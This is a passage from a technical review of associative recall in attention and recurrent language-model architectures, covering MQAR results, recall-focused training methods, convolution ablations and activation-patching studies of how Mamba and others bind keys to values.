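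When a task contains a step that two models find equally hard, a large difference between them in another step shrinks in the final score. Suppose that a model must first connect the question to the right place in the document and then copy the answer, and that both models manage the first step 23% of the time. Copying rates of 73.8% and 60.3% would then produce final scores of 17.0% and 13.9%, close to the observed 16.4% and 14.4%. The 23% is assumed, not measured, and the real process may not split cleanly into these two steps.

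The gap sometimes appears even with the original prompts. On Natural Questions, another question-answering set, attention scored 23.4% and KDA 15.3% with unedited documents and the original prompt. On FDA, which asks for particular attributes from a document, attention scored 52.7% and KDA 9.5%. Longer documents may be part of the reason. Inputs average 346 tokens for TriviaQA, 1,832 for Natural Questions and 2,271 for FDA, and the recurrent models' deficit on AR-hits also grows with distance.

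### Copying before and after fine-tuning

A more demanding test of lookup is to give a language model a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measure how well it predicts the second copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran this test on the attention model and DeltaNet. They always supplied the correct preceding tokens, so a model could get about half the tokens right from its general knowledge of English alone.

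With passages of 2,048 tokens, attention predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, so having just read the exact text barely helped it predict the copy. Attention also fell at that length, to 33%, but because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as any context it was trained on.

They then fine-tuned both models on copying. Attention copied perfectly at every length up to 4,096 tokens, where DeltaNet's accuracy rose to 99.8%. DeltaNet did better on longer passages, with 62% accuracy at 16,384 tokens, while attention dropped to 3% at 8,192. More training on long passages raised DeltaNet's accuracy at 16,384 tokens to 98%.

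DeltaNet's state was the same size before and after, so a shortage of memory can't explain its failure at 4,096 tokens. This agrees with the single-layer experiments, in which a layer with the same state size as these language models retrieved thousands of pairs. Ordinary training on text had not taught DeltaNet to use its memory this way, although it had taught attention to copy.

However, the fine-tuned DeltaNet was a much worse language model. Its accuracy on ordinary text with no earlier copy in the context fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. The experiment shows that DeltaNet's weights can support copying over long distances, but not that the model can do this and stay good at everything else.

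### Training for recall and what it costs

If recall helps a model predict only 1.7% of tokens, training may offer too little practice at it. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to provide more while keeping next-token prediction as the training task.

Sentence repetition copies passages averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same context. When copied text made up about 10% of the training tokens, the share of AR-hits rose from 1.7% to 2.86%.

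The other method, thresholded LongCE (TLCE), leaves the text alone and changes how much each token counts in the loss. It computes the probability of the correct token twice, once with the full context ($p_{\text{full}}$) and once with a window of at most 512 tokens ($p_{\text{short}}$). If the full context makes the token more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely, and the short window contains at least 128 earlier tokens, the token's weight is

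$$w = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}}{p_{\text{short}}},\, 5\right).$$

Otherwise the weight is 1. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with the full context gets a weight of 4, and one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 gets a weight of 1. The method can only strengthen what a model has begun to learn, because a distant cue that the model can't yet use does not raise $p_{\text{full}}$.

They applied these changes during the last 20% of training, without altering the architecture or the number of training tokens. The table shows the effect on KDA. "Extraction" is the average accuracy on two tests of finding attributes in documents, "Questions" is the average on four question-answering sets, and "Prefix prompts" is the average on all six when the prompt is the four words before the answer.

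| Training | Extraction | Questions | Prefix prompts | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | – |
| AR-hits weighted five times | 23.6% | 31.8% | 49.5% | 0.016 |
| Sentence repetition, 10% | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 0.012 |
| TLCE | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% | 0.033 |
| Repetition and TLCE | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% | 0.054 |

As the row for weighted AR-hits shows, counting those tokens five times as much substantially lowered the loss on them but improved benchmark results less than TLCE did. A lower loss on AR-hits therefore does not necessarily mean a better general ability to find things in a document.

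The combined method raised extraction by an average of 18.5 points and question answering by 5.2 across the four recurrent designs. It also worsened language modelling, raising mean perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText by 2.0. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used both methods throughout KDA's training, extraction reached 48.9%, compared with 52.1% for attention with standard training, and the increase in perplexity was about the same as before.

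The combined method also brought all four recurrent models' loss on distant AR-hits slightly below that of the standard attention model. But attention benefits from the same training, and the recurrent models were still 0.22 to 0.34 nats behind an attention model trained the same way, down from 0.33 to 0.56 under standard training. Training therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, and something about the architectures, or how easily they learn, accounts for the rest.

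The gains were also uneven. In one test, the model had to find a number hidden in a natural text of 4,096 tokens. The combined training lowered Gated DeltaNet's rate of complete answers from 72% to 4% with one prompt format, but raised it from 62% to 88% when the prompt was the exact words preceding the number. Each language model was trained only once, so some of these changes might not recur.

### Does MQAR predict language-modelling quality?

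Papers that introduce new architectures often justify using MQAR by saying that its scores carry over to natural text. *MDN* (2026), which proposes a new form of linear attention, calls the task "highly predictive of language modeling performance" and cites Simran Arora and colleagues. Arora's team found that the gated-convolution models that trailed attention on AR-hits also needed more width to solve MQAR, and concluded that MQAR tracks the quality of recall in text. They did not show that it ranks architectures by overall perplexity.

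*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), by Poli, Thomas and colleagues, tested whether results on small synthetic tasks predict performance at scale. Other papers rely on it, including *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026), which cites it for the claim that rankings on such tasks do predict performance at scale. Poli, Thomas and colleagues scored 21 small architectures on six tasks: three forms of recall, selective copying, compressing a string into one vector, and memorising pairs that never change. They also trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to find the best perplexity that an architecture could reach with a given amount of computation.

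Among successive improved versions of Hyena, those with higher average scores on the six tasks had lower perplexity at every level of computation. The same was true of Mamba, but that comparison covered only two versions, one with attention layers and one without. The relation was noisier across architecture families.

This is stronger evidence for a set of synthetic tests than for MQAR alone. The score that Poli and colleagues relate to perplexity is mainly an average over six tasks. Their recall tasks also had vocabularies of only 16 to 128 tokens, no larger than the models' width of 128, whereas the original MQAR had a large vocabulary. Poli and colleagues tried only three learning rates, none above 0.001, so they could have missed the narrow range in which some recurrent models learn recall.

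Attention is the most reliable architecture on MQAR, but in one of their experiments it was the worst language model of the group. When they trained models on single bytes instead of word pieces, the attention model had higher perplexity than Mamba and Hyena at every level of computation.

Dowling and colleagues tested the narrower claim about recall directly in a smaller study, training models with 14 to 17 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, on Wikipedia articles. They replaced the update rule in Gated DeltaNet and in RWKV-7 with the one from their Bayesian Layer, which had done well on MQAR, and left the surrounding parts unchanged. The new rule improved both models' average accuracy on rare pairs that had occurred in the previous 1,024 tokens. Attention was still the most accurate, as it usually is on MQAR.

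Among recurrent designs that are closer to one another, the ranking can change between synthetic tests and language modeling. DeltaNet did better than KDA in Lindqvist and Orvieto's synthetic tests of recall and copying, but KDA had the lower loss as a language model, both on ordinary tokens and on AR-hits at every distance.

On text, such models may differ in how they use their memory rather than in its capacity. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) measures how much of its memory a model uses, and links good recall of repeated word pairs in text both to the total amount used and to the ability to vary that amount within a context. A standard MQAR string has all its pairs at the start and blank filler after them, so training on it does little to teach a model when to store more and when to store less.

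## Retraining models with parts removed

A retraining ablation tests whether a model needs one of its parts to learn a task. The experimenter removes that part, trains the reduced model from random weights, and compares its accuracy with the full model's.

If the reduced model succeeds, the task does not require the missing part. If it fails, the model needed that part under that training recipe, though a different learning rate or a longer run might have succeeded without it. Neither result shows how the full model solves the task, because training can build the lookup out of whatever parts remain. A model trained without a convolution, for example, may use a method that the full model never uses. To learn whether the full model relies on a part, an experimenter has to disturb that part after training.

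Researchers disagree most about Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it. One study found that Mamba can't learn recall without it, and another found that removing it lowers Mamba's score by one percentage point.

### Near-zero recall in one study, 98% in another

Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models on AR with 32 pairs and varied the width of the convolution. The models learned the task at widths of four (the default), three and two. At a width of one, where the filter covers only the current token, recall was near zero, as it was with no convolution. Two is the smallest width that brings a key to the position of its value, so the results fit the idea that the convolution links each key to its value.

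Based also failed when its short convolution was replaced with a long one, whose weights come from a small network. A long filter can in principle copy the previous token too, so the failure probably reflects what the model learned in training rather than what the filter can represent. A short convolution doesn't guarantee success either. Hyena has one, and its two-layer version answered only about 30% of queries correctly at a width of 256.

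Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned the learning rates of one-layer models on MQAR and got a different result for Mamba:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on the query vectors only | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on the key vectors only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on the value vectors only | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on all three | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
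| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without output gate | 98% |
| Mamba's state update alone, then a feedforward network | 98% |

The output gate multiplies each entry of the layer's output by a number computed from the current token. It is separate from the forget gate, which controls how fast the state fades.

A convolution on the key vectors makes attention work by joining each key to its value, as in the construction by Li and colleagues. A convolution on the query vectors doesn't help, because in the sequence A 2 C 3 C the final position already holds C and the missing information is at the position of 3. In MQAR experiments at a width of 64, Li and colleagues found that one layer of attention with convolutions did better than two-layer versions of the other models.

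The result for value vectors is harder to explain. In the version that Li and colleagues analysed, the earlier C supplies the token after it, so the filter must include the token one place ahead. A filter that uses only earlier tokens can't include it, and Okpekpe and Orvieto do not specify which kind of filter they used.

These results show that a convolution can supply what attention lacks, but not that Mamba depends on its own convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto initially suspected that it did, but removing the convolution made almost no difference. They attribute Mamba's success to its state update, which they call S6.

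### When failure without a convolution is inevitable

Koren and colleagues removed parts of a one-layer Mamba cumulatively, training five models at each step. Their strings had 64 tokens and 16 pairs.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba without layer normalisation | 1.00 |
| Also without forgetting | 1.00 |
| Also without the output gate | 1.00 |
| Also without the activation function after the convolution | 1.00 |
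| Convolution narrowed from four tokens to two | 1.00 |
| Convolution narrowed to one token | 0.06 |

The test shows that Mamba can learn MQAR without forgetting, gating or the activation function. The result for the output gate matches Okpekpe and Orvieto's. The result for the convolution doesn't contradict theirs, though it appears to, because Koren and colleagues removed the convolution only after removing the other parts, and the model that remained could not have solved the task.

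The reason is that this model only adds. Without a convolution, each token contributes a matrix that depends on that token alone. After A 2 C 3 the state is

$$S = v_A k_A^\top + v_2 k_2^\top + v_C k_C^\top + v_3 k_3^\top .$$

After A 3 C 2 the state is the same, because it sums the same four terms in a different order. A query for C therefore gets the same output in both cases, although the right answer is 3 in one and 2 in the other. Changing the learning rate or state size can't fix this, and neither can adding a feedforward network after the layer, because its input would also be identical.

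The model's state can still retain which values occurred without retaining which key each was paired with. Choosing at random among 16 values would give a score of 1/16, or 0.0625, which matches the measured 0.06. Koren and colleagues explain the score the same way.

The argument does not apply to the complete Mamba, whose state fades as it processes tokens. Fading makes token order matter, so A 2 C 3 and A 3 C 2 leave different states. The delta rule also depends on order, because it looks up what the state already contains before each write. The sum above therefore does not rule out these models learning to bind pairs without a convolution, though they may not learn to do so.

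Attention is sensitive to token order only because of position information and the rule that each token can attend only to earlier ones. When Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model without position information, its accuracy on AR fell from 100% to 5.62% at a width of 256. That model also had no convolution, so it lacked the usual means of finding the previous token.

Whether forgetting can be removed without harm also depends on the task. In standard MQAR, each key has only one value, so nothing in the list goes out of date. Koren and colleagues also trained simplified linear models on strings in which each key appeared several times with different values, and the model had to return the latest one. With $N_k$ values per key, a one-layer model was right about $1/N_k$ of the time, the same as guessing among that key's values. Adding a second layer helped. They explain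 that the first layer can read the old value, and the second can then write the difference between the new value and the old one. This would reproduce the effect of the delta rule with two layers that only add.

### Changing one part at a fixed state size

Boesch and Wee designed their experiment to isolate the convolution, the rule that updates the state, and decay (their name for forgetting). All models had one layer, a width of 32 and a recurrent state of 1,024 entries. The table gives mean accuracy with 32 pairs, first without each part and then with it. The middle column uses one learning rate for all models, and the last uses the best rate they found for each model.

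| Part | Model | Shared rate | Tuned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 → 0.983 | 0.870 → 0.999 |
| Convolution | Simplified Mamba-2 | 0.151 → 0.592 | 0.172 → – |
| Removal term | RWKV-7 without convolution | 0.390 → 0.653 | – |
| Removal term | RWKV-7 with convolution | 0.958 → 0.992 | 0.997 → 1.000 |
| Decay | DeltaNet without convolution | 0.561 → 0.518 | – → 0.870 |

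A dash marks a score that Boesch and Wee do not give.

At the shared learning rate, the convolution raised the gated DeltaNet's score by 0.465 and the simplified Mamba-2's by 0.441. Tuning the learning rate reduced the convolution's effect on the gated DeltaNet to 0.129, so most of the original difference was due to the learning rate. Boesch and Wee tried three rates for the version without a convolution, and the highest, 0.003, worked best, so a wider search might shrink the remaining gap further.

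Mamba-2 has a diagonal state update, meaning that each entry fades without mixing with the others. Without a convolution, it never averaged more than 0.172 with 32 pairs, even after tuning. That score is not evidence of recall, since one-layer attention scored as much without using the pairings. Mamba-2 did better on shorter lists, averaging 0.230 with 16 pairs and 0.582 with 8 at the shared rate.

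Boesch and Wee estimate that the convolution adds 0.42 to Mamba-2's score after tuning, but they compare a tuned model without the convolution (0.172) to an untuned model with it (0.592). Tuning both could widen the gap. The official Mamba-2 code, which includes a convolution, scored 0.955 with a tuned learning rate, although other differences in the code may account for some of its advantage.

The task format may also enlarge the effect. In these strings, a masked token follows each queried key, and the model must answer at that token. A query for C looks like "C ?", and a layer without a convolution computes its query vector at the question mark from the question mark alone. The convolution can bring C to that position, as well as join C to 3 earlier in the string. In the experiments of Aryaman Arora and colleagues and of Okpekpe and Orvieto, the model answers at the queried key itself,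 so only the joining of key to value is necessary.

To process a sequence one token at a time, a convolution of width four must store the three previous inputs. Here that takes 3 × 32 = 96 numbers, equal to about 9% of the 1,024-entry state. The comparison is therefore not perfectly matched, but the gains can't come from storing the list in this buffer, because it holds only the last three tokens and the list has 64.

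**Transition rule.** RWKV-7 combines fading with a removal term that erases part of what the state holds under a given key, much as the delta rule does. Boesch and Wee switched off only this term. Without a convolution, removing it lowered the score by 0.263 in the runs in the table. In a repeat with the rebinding control, the drop was 0.319 with 32 pairs and 0.191 with 16. With a convolution, the drop was 0.034, and tuning reduced it to almost zero.

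The convolution and the removal term can partly substitute for each other. Adding the convolution to RWKV-7 without the removal term raised its score from 0.390 to 0.958, nearly as high as the version with both. At tuned learning rates, all the versions with a convolution score close to perfect, so a test with 32 pairs is too easy to show whether the removal term still helps them. The removal term could matter with more pairs or a smaller state.

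This interaction can make comparisons between whole architectures misleading. In the repeat, Mamba-2 with its usual convolution averaged 0.849, while RWKV-7 without one averaged 0.702, even though adding the removal term improved recall within RWKV-7. Adding a convolution as well raised RWKV-7's score to 0.992. Comparing only the first two scores would make Mamba-2's diagonal update look better than an update with a removal term.

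**Decay.** In the earlier comparison of random seeds, DeltaNet had similar average scores with and without a forget gate over 20 runs each, but four of the runs without the gate clearly succeeded, while those with it all scored between 0.30 and 0.80. The discussion in Boesch and Wee's paper still lists a drop of 0.32 from decay, which is the difference in the first three runs. They tuned only the version with the gate, so the effect of decay at tuned rates remains unknown.

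The convolution made a larger difference on the collision-key task, where later pairs reuse the original keys and the first pairing is the correct one. Boesch and Wee used two-layer gated DeltaNets that read the string in both directions. When the distance between the pairs and the query grew during training, nine of ten models with a convolution succeeded, and none of ten without it did. In a related experiment with distances drawn at random, the models without a convolution averaged 0.128 and the rebinding control did not lower their score, so even with two layers they showed no sign of using the pairings.

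### Using memory without storing the pairings

A failed ablation could mean that the model made too little use of its state. In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun and colleagues propose a way to measure that use. They write a layer as a table $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ gives the effect of the input at position $j$ on the output at position $i$. To measure memory at position $i$, they take the block that links all inputs before $i$ to all outputs from $i$ onwards. The effective state size is the rank of this block, which is the number of linearly independent rows in it.

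For a layer with fixed weights, this rank equals the size of the smallest state that could carry forward the influence of past inputs. A convolution of width four has a rank of at most three per channel, because only the three previous inputs can affect later outputs. For layers whose weights depend on the input, the rank is a lower bound on the state size that an equivalent recurrence needs. Parnichkun and colleagues usually replace the exact rank with a smoother estimate, because small numerical errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank.

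Their MQAR models had two sequence mixers and two layers that processed each position separately. They compared softmax attention with linear attention that had no decay, fixed decay or token-dependent decay. Across many models and settings, effective state size correlated with accuracy. Boesch and Wee also cite the study as finding that recall accuracy collapses in many linear designs without their convolutions.

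But a model can have a large effective state without having stored the pairings. The purely additive model from the previous example could use every entry of its state and still be unable to tell A 2 C 3 from A 3 C 2. Measuring memory use can identify a reduced model that leaves its state unused, but not one that fails because its state holds the wrong information.

Evidence from other tasks also favours keeping the convolution. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that removing it from Mamba-2 lowered performance to the level of gated linear attention, both on synthetic tasks and in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Adding similar small convolutions to gated linear attention made it comparable to Mamba-2. In one of the synthetic tasks, a model must follow a chain of lookups like those in AR. With the added convolutions, gated linear attention could follow four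 links instead of one.

Allen-Zhu deliberately left AR out of the set, calling it a shallow task that small models solve easily. The experiments therefore don't show whether Mamba needs the convolution for AR, though they do show that it is useful well beyond AR. The language-model results are less certain than the synthetic ones, because changing the random seed at this scale can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

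### What could explain the clash

The studies differ in many ways besides their results:

| Setting | Arora and colleagues | Okpekpe and Orvieto | Boesch and Wee | Koren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 16–256 | 64–2,048 | 32 | 64 |
| Pairs | 32 | 4–64 | 8–32 | 16 |
| Vocabulary | 8,192, separate keys and values | 8,192, shared | 26 values | 128, separate keys and values |
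| Queries per string | 1 | One per pair | Several | One per pair |
| Learning rates | 0.00003–0.03 | Fine grid | 0.0003–0.003 | Peak of 0.01 |
| Feedforward network | No | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Forgetting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mamba without convolution | Near 0 | 98% | 58% with 8 pairs, at most 17% with 32 (Mamba-2) | 6% |

The ranges for Okpekpe and Orvieto cover all their experiments, because their ablation table does not give the width or the number of pairs. Attention's score of 2% is close to 1/64, so the table probably comes from their hardest setting, with 64 pairs in 512 tokens.

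Two of the differences are poor explanations for the higher score. A shared vocabulary should make the task harder, and using one layer instead of two is unlikely to help enough. Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that, with the convolution in place, one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% and two-layer Mamba 91.25%, a much smaller difference than the one between near zero and 98%.

The learning rate is a better candidate. Aryaman Arora and colleagues searched a wide range, but they trained only about 200 models per experiment. With seven architectures and five widths, that allows about six learning rates per combination, each four times the last. If the convolution experiment used a similar grid, it could have missed a narrow range of rates that work. Gated DeltaNet's improvement from 0.518 to 0.870 shows how much the learning rate can matter without a convolution, although the simplified Mamba-2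 did not improve in the same way.

The amount of training also differed. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained their models for 16 passes over about 100,000 strings, with one graded answer per string, for a total of about 1.6 million graded answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained theirs for 50 passes over 100,000 strings, with 4 to 64 graded answers per string, for a total of 20 million to 320 million. A model without a convolution may learn the task so slowly that this difference determines whether it succeeds.

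Width and the feedforward network could also contribute. A wider Mamba has a larger state and a longer output vector, so it can carry more information about the list to the query position. A feedforward network can then combine that information nonlinearly. Aryaman Arora and colleagues used Mamba models without a feedforward network, though the models' second layer could do some of this combining.

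None of these papers explains how Mamba binds pairs without a convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto credit the state update because the model still works when they remove the other parts, but they do not show how the update joins a key to its value. The amount a token's trace has faded may indicate when the token arrived. If the state halves at every step, then after A 2 C 3 the traces of the four tokens have strengths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. After A 3 C 2, the trace of 3 has a strength of 1/4 and the trace of 2 has a strength of 1. If the output preserved these strengths, a later feedforward network could pick out the value whose trace is twice as strong as C's.

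This is a conjecture, and it fits only some of the evidence. It fits the failure of Koren and colleagues' model, which had no forgetting and so no time stamps. But Aryaman Arora and colleagues' Mamba models and the simplified Mamba-2 had forgetting and still failed with 32 pairs. Time stamps would also be hard to read on a long list, where many traces have similar strengths. Mamba can join related tokens in some other way, since it learns ATR without a convolution.

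A direct test would start with the model that scored 98% and change one setting at a time towards those of Aryaman Arora and colleagues: remove the feedforward network, reduce the width, grade a single answer per string, then use a coarser grid of learning rates. The step at which recall collapsed would identify a condition that Mamba needs when it has no convolution. Researchers would still need to trace the key and value through the 98% model to find out how it joins them.

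## Interventions on trained models

An experimenter can study how a trained model works by keeping its weights fixed, changing one of its internal activations (the vectors it computes on the way to an answer), and checking whether the answer changes. Aryaman Arora and colleagues did this with seven architectures to find where in the string, and in which layer, each one connects a key with its value.

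### Corrupting a key and restoring one activation

Their tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation with the one that the same part of the model computed for a different input. Each string in their version of AR has 32 pairs, a divider token and one query. A string with four pairs is enough to show the procedure:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 | C

The vertical bar is the divider, and the correct answer is 3. The test has four steps:

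1. Run the model on this string, save its activations, and note the probability it gives to 3. This is the original likelihood.
2. Replace the first C with another key, such as H, and run the model again. Nothing in the corrupted string A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 | C links C to 3, so the probability of 3 should fall. If it doesn't, the model was not using the pair.
3. Run the corrupted string once more, but at one point in the computation put back a single vector saved in step 1. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
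4. Note the new probability of 3, which is the restored likelihood.

The attribution score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 3 a probability of 0.90 on the original string and 0.03 on the corrupted one, which is about chance for 32 values. A restored likelihood of 0.90 then scores 1, and one of 0.465 scores 0.5.

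Aryaman Arora and colleagues intervened at the input and output of each layer, and at the input and output of the sequence mixer and feedforward network inside it. In a two-layer model, the most informative place to intervene is between the layers, where the second layer receives one vector for each position in the string and the experimenter restores just one of them.

Suppose restoring the vector at the value, 3, recovers the answer. The token there is 3 in both strings, so the original and corrupted vectors can differ only in what the first layer brought from the key. The model must have carried out the two steps of induction, with the first layer recording something about C at the position of 3 and the second layer using that record to answer the query.

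If restoring the vector at the query recovers the answer, the first layer had already carried the association to the end of the string. Aryaman Arora and colleagues call this mechanism direct retrieval.

The third possibility is that only the vector at the key works. In that case the first layer has not yet moved the relevant information, and the second layer does the whole lookup. This is also direct retrieval, but one layer later.

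| Vector restored between the layers | Two-layer induction | Direct retrieval in the first layer | Direct retrieval in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the key (first C) | No effect | No effect | Answer returns |
| At the value (3) | Answer returns | No effect | No effect |
| At the query (last C) | No effect | Answer returns | No effect |

Restoring the same positions at other depths would be much less informative. Restoring the key before the first layer undoes the corruption, and restoring the query position after the last layer recovers the answer in every model, because the model produces its answer at that position.

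### Similar scores, different positions

Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models with widths from 16 to 256 on a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, using a range of learning rates, and tested each model on 320 strings. They analysed only models in which the corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 0.01, because the attribution score divides by this drop and is unstable when the drop is small. For example, if the probability falls only from 0.04 to 0.03, an unrelated change of 0.005 moves the score by 0.5.

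| Architecture | Accuracy on AR | Position where restoration works |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% at widths of 32 and above | Value |
| Based | Up to 99% | Value |
| Mamba | 90.3% at a width of 256 | Query; sometimes key |
| DeltaNet | Close behind attention and Based | Query |
| Hyena | About 30% at a width of 256 | Query in the best models, query and key in weaker ones |
| H3 | Low | Query in the best models, query and key in weaker ones |
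| BaseConv | Too low to analyse, with one exception | Value, in that one model |

Nearly all the attention models had an attribution score of 1 at the value. Based also recovered at the value, even though its linear attention has a fixed-size state. A fixed-size memory therefore does not force a model to use direct retrieval.

The best evidence that accuracy can hide such differences comes from two models with similar scores. Based scored 92.0% at a width of 32, and Mamba scored 90.3% at a width of 256, but Based recovered at the value and Mamba at the query. With 320 test strings, the 1.7-point difference in scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily come from the choice of strings. However, Mamba needed eight times the width to come this close, and a wider Based model scores higher.

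Models of the same architecture can differ too. Mamba retrieved the answer in different layers at widths of 32 and 64, where it scored 74.4% and 79.4%. These scores are further apart, and their difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

At a width of 256, Hyena and Mamba both recover at the query, but Mamba answers about three times as many queries correctly, so the position of recovery does not determine the score either. Version 2 of the paper linked the lower scores of most SSMs to direct retrieval, which it described as less efficient than induction. Direct retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba has the same label as Hyena and scores nearly as high as attention.

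Two further experiments tested the labels by changing the number of layers. If direct retrieval takes only one layer, a model that uses it should score nearly as well with one layer as with two. Hyena scored 31.56% with one layer and 29.69% with two, and Mamba also did slightly better with one. Attention and Based failed with one layer, as expected of models that rely on two-layer induction. Based's failure is weaker evidence because its first layer contains only a convolution, so the one-layer version has no linear attention.

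Aryaman Arora and colleagues restored the sequence mixer's output at the query position in three-layer models, one layer at a time, to see which layer delivers the answer. It was usually the first layer in Hyena and Mamba. Some Mamba models used the third layer, but none used the second. Attention and Based mostly used the second layer, the earliest where two-layer induction can finish.

### Inside a Mamba layer

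The boundary test treats everything inside a layer as one step. Researchers often call interchange interventions activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a restored activation already reflects clean versions of all earlier steps. In the original run, Mamba's short convolution and recurrent state both received the correct key, and both affected the vector at the query. Restoring this vector therefore shows that the first layer delivered the association, but not how the layer formed it.

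Version 2, from June 2025, drew the stronger conclusion that Mamba writes the association directly to the query, without the intermediate record that induction uses. It listed as a limitation that Aryaman Arora and colleagues had not intervened inside sequence mixers, because their tools could not access intermediate values in the fast code that runs them.

In version 3, from January 2026, intervening on the short convolution showed that it moves information about the key to the position of the *next* key. In A 2 C 3 F 9, information about C moves to F. At F, a convolution of width four covers both C and the answer, 3. The table shows what convolutions of different widths cover at three positions.

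| Width | At the value, 3 | At the next key, F | At the next value, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | F | 9 |
| 2 | C 3 | 3 F | F 9 |
| 3 | 2 C 3 | C 3 F | 3 F 9 |
| 4 | A 2 C 3 | 2 C 3 F | C 3 F 9 |

With its default convolution width of four, Mamba could join the key C to the value 3 at any of three positions. One model with a width of 32 moved the key information to the value position instead, so models with the same architecture can learn to use different positions. With a convolution of width two, Mamba could join the pair only at the value position. Koren and colleagues trained a simplified linear Mamba with that width, and its weights do join the pair there.

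From these results, Aryaman Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba performs induction through its short convolution, not its SSM. The convolution brings the key to a later position, the recurrence stores the association, and the query retrieves it before the layer produces its output. The theory of one-layer recurrent models predicts this pattern, in which the association is held in the recurrent state and doesn't appear between layers.

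| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Six | Seven, with DeltaNet added |
| Mamba on AR at a width of 256 | 91.25% | 90.3% |
| Mamba's recovery between layers | Query | Query |
| Intervention inside the Mamba layer | None | On the short convolution |
| Conclusion about Mamba | Direct retrieval without an intermediate record | Induction inside one layer |

Versions 2 and 3 report the same observation between the layers but interpret it differently. The abstract of version 2 stated that SSMs other than Based compute associations only at the last state. Version 3 says that they "seem to" do so, then gives evidence that Mamba does something else. The convolution experiment covers only Mamba, so it does not show whether DeltaNet, Hyena and H3, which also recover at the query, have a hidden record too.

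The new result also makes Mamba look more like Based. A two-layer Based model has a short convolution in the first layer and linear attention in the second. The boundary between them falls after the join and before the lookup, so the test finds a record at the value. A Mamba layer contains both a short convolution and a recurrence, so the boundary falls after both steps. Part of the difference between "value" and "query" in the results therefore comes from how designers divide the operations into layers. The two models still differ in where they make the join, but whether that is a different algorithm depends on the standard of comparison.

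Corrupting the key traces only information about the key, because the rest of the string stays the same. The experiment shows that information about C reaches the position of F. The convolution's window and the correct answers suggest that Mamba stores 3 under C at that position, but the experiment does not test this directly. Replacing 3 with 7 and restoring individual positions in the same way would show where the value enters the state.

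The convolution's role also depends on the model. In an experiment from version 2, widening the convolution made Mamba retrieve more often in the first layer and less often in the second. A Mamba model retrained without any convolution can also recall pairs, and Boesch and Wee note that this leaves the source of Mamba's recall in dispute once researchers tune the learning rate. This model's recall is compatible with the intervention result, which identifies what the convolution does in models that have one.

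*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier found a similar shift in a language model with 370 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The model read a sentence that named three friends, then a second sentence in which two of them gave something to someone, and had to supply the third name. Layer 39 was a bottleneck for this task, and its state appeared to register each name one position late.

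Either an earlier layer or the convolution in layer 39 could have caused the delay. To find out, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso split the convolution into one term for the current token and one for each token before it. At the position after a name, they replaced one term at a time with its counterpart from a sentence with a different name. The term for the previous token mattered, which showed that the convolution in layer 39 causes the delay. They did not know why. In their sentences a comma or an ordinary word follows each name, so the delay can't serve to join a key to a random value, as in AR.

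They also found that layer 39 sends almost all of its task-relevant information to the last position. In a reduced version of the model, removing the layer's connections from all other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

### Associative Treecall: the same score after removing the convolution

In ATR, the key is a child token and the value is its parent, which comes later in the string at a varying distance. Take the string from the small grammar introduced earlier:

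a c b e f d | b

The correct answer to the query is d, the parent of b. The experimenter replaces the first b and then restores the original vector at that position, at d, or at the query. If restoring the vector at d recovers the correct answer, then the first layer had recorded the child at its parent's position.

Version 2 reports results for four kinds of grammar, with at most 5 or 10 symbols per rule and 20 or 8,192 ordinary tokens. With 10-symbol rules and 20 tokens, Mamba scored 92.19% at a width of 256 and attention scored 80.94%, even though longer rules allow larger and more variable distances, which might be expected to hurt a model with a short convolution. Attention was slightly ahead only with the 8,192-token vocabulary and at widths of 64 or less.

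Recovery occurred at broadly the same positions as in AR. Attention, Based and BaseConv mostly recovered at the parent, and Mamba, Hyena and H3 at the child or the query. With 8,192 tokens, the models that used direct retrieval tended to perform the lookup in the second layer. With 20 tokens, they used a mixture of both layers.

Version 3 adds results for Mamba models without convolutions. They scored 93.4% on ATR, close to Based's 92.2%, a difference of about 4 strings out of 320. These Mamba models recovered at the parent, so they had learned two-layer induction like that of attention and Based, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

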